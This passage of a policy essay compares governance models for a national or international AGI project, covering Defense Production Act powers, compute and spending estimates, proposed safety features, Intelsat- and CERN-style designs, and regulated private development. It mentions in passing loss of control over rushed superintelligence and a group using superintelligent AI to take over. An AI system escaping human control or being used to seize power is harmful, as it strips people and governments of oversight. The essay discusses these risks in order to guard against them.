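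One weakness in the argument about command is that governments are restrained partly by their need for people, who can refuse to cooperate. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that AGI could automate policing, propaganda and intelligence work, which would make a coup easier. The institutions that Aschenbrenner trusts would therefore have to keep working without many of the people they now depend on. If the project followed Groves's example, they would also have to do so in secret.

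Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, quotes the full AGI recommendation from the 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, where it was listed first. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating for the things they need. DX is the highest priority an American defense order can carry, much like the AAA rating Groves used. The rating would put the government first in line for Nvidia's chips, computing time in existing data centers, and electrical transformers.

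Ball found that the report, nearly 800 pages long, mentioned AGI nowhere else and never explained why the country needed such a program. He asked who would lead it, who would choose between the companies' different technical approaches, and whether their many foreign employees could take part. He also doubted that much bigger models would be worth the money, though progress since then is evidence against that view. Nobody in government has answered his questions about management.

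Some people want public ownership for democratic reasons rather than to beat China. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for "public AI", meaning models that governments or other public bodies build openly and with accountability to the public. They want it as an alternative to the companies' models, not a state monopoly. It would do little about Aschenbrenner's worries, because the companies would keep racing and foreign rivals could use whatever the public project published.

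### What the law allows

The simplest way for the US government to get an AGI project is to buy one through contracts with existing companies, as the Army did with DuPont in the Manhattan Project. This requires funding from Congress and the companies' consent, which may come with conditions, as Anthropic's did with the Pentagon.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War, lets the President go further. Three of its titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the government compel companies to accept its contracts and put them first. Title III lets it help companies expand production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII lets it collect information and arrange voluntary agreements between companies, which can protect them from antitrust suits. Such an agreement could be useful if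 rival AI companies pooled their work.

Rozenshtein explains that the compulsion in Title I comes in several strengths:

- **Priority.** The government can go to the front of the queue for a product the company already sells. Agencies do this regularly, including for software.
- **Forced contracts.** The President can require a company to accept work it is capable of doing. It is unclear whether this covers products the company does not already make.
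- **Allocation.** The President can decide who receives materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War and has barely used the power since.

A government might be able to create a monopoly just by allocating AI chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a government that took enough of the country's chips for its own project would in effect ban large training runs everywhere else, without nationalizing any company. Lawyers dispute whether the government could take the chips without approval from Congress or the courts.

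Making a company invent something would be harder. Under the default rules, a company may turn down a priority order for an item it does not supply, and an order to train a new kind of model looks like an order for a new product. Courts have also been skeptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague wording. The Act is therefore a better tool for getting chips and electricity than for making unwilling people do research.

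The Defense Production Act does not let the government seize a company. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills on his own authority. Nationalizing an AI company would probably require a new law and compensation for its owners.

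The Defense Production Act is in force until December 11, 2026. It lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot put priority ratings on new contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The latest extension moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). It was one clause in a spending bill that became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

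A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41–0 in April. The limit might not restrain a President much, since Presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

The Defense Production Act's budget is small by the standards of AI. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for all uses of the Act in 2027.

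Export controls let the government block or delay the release of an AI model at almost no cost, but they can't make a company train one. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis Lawfare published in October, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

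### What a government project would add

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4 percent, would have been about $122 billion in 2025. For Apollo's peak, they use 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. This percentage is twice Stine's share for Apollo because it includes all of NASA's spending.

Four companies now spend far more than this. In October *Fortune* reported planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, or roughly $740 billion altogether. Using the GDP figure implied by Berg and Ho's numbers:

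$740 billion / $30.5 trillion ≈ 2.4 percent

That is six times the Manhattan Project's share. Some of the money pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and buildings abroad, but if only a third went to AI, that third would still match NASA's share at the peak of Apollo. A government that spent the same share as the Manhattan Project or Apollo would therefore not outspend the industry.

It might still train a bigger model by pooling the industry's chips. Berg and Ho, who wrote for the research group Epoch AI, measured training runs in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations they take. One of their calculations has this form:

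size of run = dollars spent on chips × operations per second per dollar × seconds of training × share of full speed achieved

The first calculation assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware, chips that improved by 30 percent a year, and a 100-day training run at 40 percent of full speed. It also assumed less precise arithmetic, which doubled the speed, and gave a total of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. A second calculation, based on Nvidia's sales, gave 3 × 10^29, and the final estimate was 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027. This is 10,000 times as much computing as OpenAI used for GPT-4 and about 500 times as much as the largest known run as of mid-2025.

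Private spending has since overtaken the $244 billion budget that Berg and Ho imagined, as the four companies plan to spend three times that much in 2026. But no company has put as much computing in one place as Berg and Ho's run would use. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data center had 946 megawatts for its computers, about an eighth as much.

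The government's main contribution would therefore be to combine existing resources. Berg and Ho thought this alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing and bring progress forward by about a year. They thought their full project, with the extra spending, would bring it forward by two years.

Both figures leave out some difficulties. Companies use many of these chips to run models for paying customers, so a 100-day training run on all of them would shut down much of the industry's business. Very large runs also need smaller trial runs first, which take time however many chips are available. Berg and Ho thought the government could requisition electricity under the Defense Production Act, but it would now have to rely on priority orders or allocation instead.

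### Safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, and asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it does. Interviews with experts led to seven features:

1. **Information escalation.** Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set multiple, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Staff can also dissent anonymously through a representative, with legal protection for whistleblowers.
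2. **Pause protocols.** The project sets limits in advance that would halt the work. Both technical staff and leaders can call an emergency stop, and each new stage needs a positive argument that it is safe.
3. **A board with legal power.** Congress gives technical experts the authority to approve or refuse major steps, such as training a new model.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks how managers handle risks. Another, separate from those managers, estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
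5. **A geopolitics division.** Its staff track rivals' progress and prepare plans for events such as a stolen model, a military threat or an attempt to seize power from inside the project.
6. **A verification project.** Researchers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement on AI, possibly using features built into the chips.
7. **A plan for automated research.** The board limits what AI systems may do as researchers, and oversight grows as they speed up the work.

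The model for urgent reports is CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, the typical delay fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Several of these features address failures of earlier projects. At NASA, for example, warnings about North American Aviation and Challenger apparently didn't reach top officials. The Columbia investigators also thought NASA should have done something close to requiring a positive argument for safety. Rickover had both the authority to stop work and the responsibility for getting it done, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse separates the two. Separating them is slower but depends less on finding someone like Rickover.

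The board would be the hardest part to get and keep. A President who thought China was about to win could press the board to approve a risky step or ask Congress to abolish it. Its members would also judge mainly whether the AI was safe to build. The proposal is much less specific about what the government could later do with the AI.

### Intelsat and CERN as models

Some proposals would share control between countries, and they borrow from two older organizations. One is Intelsat, which began in 1964 as a joint venture to run communications satellites. Comsat, a private American company created by Congress, managed the system and started with about 61 percent of the votes. Important decisions also needed support from other members holding at least 12.5 percent of the votes. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the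 governing board. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own network, Intersputnik.

CERN, which 12 European countries founded in 1954, shares power more equally. Richer members pay more, but every member has one vote on the council. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the organization to publish its results.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* follows Intelsat closely. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work. Members would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP outside the project unless the project approved them. This limit is only about two and a half times the largest run Berg and Ho knew of.

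The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would own a combined 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that respected the rules, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would get none.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote. These include choosing the company, deciding when to deploy a model, and setting limits on what the model is trained to value. The nine founders together would have 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision. If one of the eight smaller founders, with an average share, voted no, the rest would have about 65 percent and would need votes from outside the group.

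Under the proposal's summary, two-thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision, so any four of the nine could block it. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this rule out. Without it, the United States could bypass most of its allies by getting about 15 percent of the votes elsewhere, for example from countries that had bought shares.

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. Half the computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could disable the data centers. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders.

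One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which requires a minimum number of holders to cooperate. In the simplest case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Two holders can draw the line and read off the secret, but one holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. More complicated curves raise the minimum to three holders or more.

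Splitting the weights would protect them well in storage but less well in use. Running the model requires all of the weights, so whoever controlled a working data center could try to copy them. Washington might also find the kill switches unacceptable. Forethought suggests that each country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

On this account, the United States would join to share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also press it to join by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed superintelligence was close. The author has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

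American control makes the plan more acceptable to the US government but less so to China's. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union believed the Baruch Plan did. Under the Intelsat model, China could buy only a minority stake in a project meant mainly to preserve American leadership while sharing some of the benefits.

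A "CERN for AI" would share control more evenly among countries, usually through a public laboratory with its own computers. One vote per country works for particle physics because the results have little immediate military or commercial value. For AGI, the same rule would require the United States to give up most of its influence over a technology in which it leads. The laboratory could be useful for safety research, where publishing is less dangerous, but it would not stop anyone else from racing to build AGI.

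The most centralized proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis put forward in 2023. It would be the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A real monopoly could move as slowly as it chose, but it would lose the protection that parallel approaches provide if one fails.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more gradual path to a joint project. The United States, its allies and their companies would start with a pilot, expand it if it worked, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. The pilot would show whether the partners could work together before they merged everything. An international agency would inspect AI development, and only countries that accepted its rules could import advanced chips. These import limits would be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear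 equipment, because many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

### Selling shares in AGI

Bostrom would give foreigners a stake by letting them buy shares. In one version of the model, a single American company develops AGI, and people and governments everywhere can invest, up to perhaps 20 percent for any one country. The US government regulates the company and can block unsafe products, but promises not to nationalize it or impose special taxes on it. Some of its data centers are abroad, to make the company harder to seize. Another version has several such companies. The present arrangement is close to this version, and became closer when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

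Bostrom argues that this relies on property law, which people already understand and mostly respect, and that rich and powerful people in rival countries would have a reason to want the company to succeed. He also makes a surprising claim about fairness, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population, shared control equally and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be:

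1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

He estimates the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

The arithmetic is right, but it sets a low standard, since the richest 1 percent of people own almost half the world's wealth. It also counts owning shares as control, though small shareholders rarely decide what a company does, and large fund managers cast many of their votes for them. The promise not to seize the company would matter most, and be hardest to keep, after AGI had made the company enormously rich or essential to the military. Bostrom recognizes this danger and proposes giving so many influential people a stake that seizure would be politically damaging.

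He also accepts that China would probably continue its own work. Shares would give China part of the profits but would not guarantee access to the technology, because the US government could still restrict exports.

### Plan A: spreading development out

The AI Futures Project proposes slowing AI down without creating a monopoly. In its scenario, AI 2040's *Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", modeled on nuclear deterrence, each country could destroy the other's AI computing power. The scenario is a recommendation, and its six authors say they do not expect it to happen.

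Some advocates of public research object to a single winner of the AGI race even if its AI is safe. A tiny group, or one person, would then control "the world's only army of superintelligences" for some months, and might use it to take over. Public research would let governments see what everyone was doing and enforce limits.

Plan A avoids the dangers that secrecy created at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, but it depends heavily on the agreement lasting. If the agreement broke down, dozens of companies would know the latest methods and could start racing from nearly the same position. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Openness usually speeds research up, as it did in sequencing the human genome, so the slowdown would have to come from limits on training and from inspections good enough to find secret projects. A state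 monopoly, by contrast, can slow down easily, but outsiders may be unable to see what it is doing.

### The case against a race

Many critics think a national AGI project would be dangerous even if well run, because other countries would respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three ways it could go wrong.

The United States could lose the race or end up in a war. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might think they would win, and a country that feared its nuclear weapons would soon be useless might be quick to fire them in a crisis. Either side, in a hurry, could also build something that people cannot control. The three philosophers and political scientists think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American project might provoke the competition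 it was meant to win.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the case for racing to build superintelligence also gives reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power, a rival has good reason to attack before the project finishes, and losing control of it would be a catastrophe for the winner too. They conclude that each country would prefer mutual restraint to a race if it could trust the other to hold back, which makes verification more useful than speed.

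Aschenbrenner replies that competition already exists and that only a country with a lead can slow down for safety without falling behind. This argument is strong if the lead is long and the country uses it to slow down. Hatz cites work by the philosopher Toby Ord that suggests the lead would be short. Ord expects important ideas to leak and rivals to stay close behind, even with security like that of Los Alamos. To slow down, project leaders would also have to admit that they were using up a lead they had been told to protect.

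People on both sides may be overestimating the advantage of building superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues discuss the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If he is right, states have less reason to attack an AI project or to rush to finish one first.

Other critics reject the comparison with nuclear weapons altogether. Ball asks how wise a Manhattan Project for electricity or computers would have sounded, since armies used both for nearly everything rather than as particular weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the common objections: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop it, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly.

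Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, because we can learn from seeing why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons clearly would not work for AI. Nuclear history also makes ambitious ideas easier to take seriously, since governments gave the Baruch Plan real debate. This defense is convincing for research, but a slogan such as "a new Manhattan Project" usually leaves out the differences that make the comparison informative.

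### Regulated private development

The main alternative to all these projects is to leave AI with private companies and regulate them more strictly. Belfield describes how the rules could tighten in stages. At first, companies would have to notify the government before a large training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they would need permission. Auditors would check how data centers were used, and regulators could refuse to let a company release a dangerous model.

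Governments already have a lot of control over private defense companies through tools that Bostrom lists: security clearances, limits on foreign ownership, officials stationed in factories, and the power of being the main customer. Using these tools on AI companies would keep the staffing advantages of OSRD-style contracts. Several companies would continue trying different methods, and an official who shut down an unsafe model would not be ending the government's own program. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because of a similar conflict of interest, since the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

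Aschenbrenner's objection about speed is fairly strong here. Bostrom agrees that ordinary rulemaking could not keep up with very rapid progress, and suggests putting government representatives inside the company or creating a joint oversight board. The arrangement would then closely resemble a government project, though with private owners and a separate regulator.

Regulation also leaves companies competing with each other and with China. A law that slowed every American company equally would deal with the competition among them, but probably not the competition with China. The case for regulation is strongest if progress is gradual enough for officials to learn from each model before the next one arrives. It gets weaker if AI begins to improve itself within weeks, although a government that had never regulated the companies would also be poorly prepared to take them over.

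The table compares the designs as their supporters describe them, with judgments about the likely weak points.

| Design | Command | Secrecy | Talent | Safety | Control of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government project | President and a short chain of command | Very strict | Clearances would exclude many foreign researchers, and others might quit | Could use a lead to slow down, but a foreign race adds pressure | The President, with little outside checking |
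| US project with the seven safety features | Project leaders and an expert board | Strict, with protected ways to dissent | Same problems, though safeguards might reassure some people | Staff, leaders or the board could stop training | Mostly the President |
| Allied public-private partnership | Governments and companies jointly | Strict at shared sites | Could draw on allied countries | A pilot would reveal problems early | Partners would have to negotiate it |
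| Intelsat model | US majority, two-thirds for major decisions | Very strict, with divided weights | Could draw on members' researchers | A monopoly could slow down | US, with some power for allies to block |
| CERN-style laboratory | One vote per country | Low, since it publishes | Open to members' scientists, but pay might be low | Outsiders could check its work, but it would not control other developers | Anyone could use published results |
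| Open global investment | Company board, under government rules | Ordinary company secrecy, or stricter if the government insists | Researchers keep private-sector pay | Depends on the host government | Company and host government |
| Plan A | Many companies, under a US–China agreement | Research is public | Researchers stay spread out | Slow progress with inspections, if the agreement lasts | Spread among companies and governments |
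| Regulated private companies | Company executives | Company secrecy, with access for inspectors | Little change | Depends on the regulator, and competition continues | Contracts and law, with buyers free to switch |
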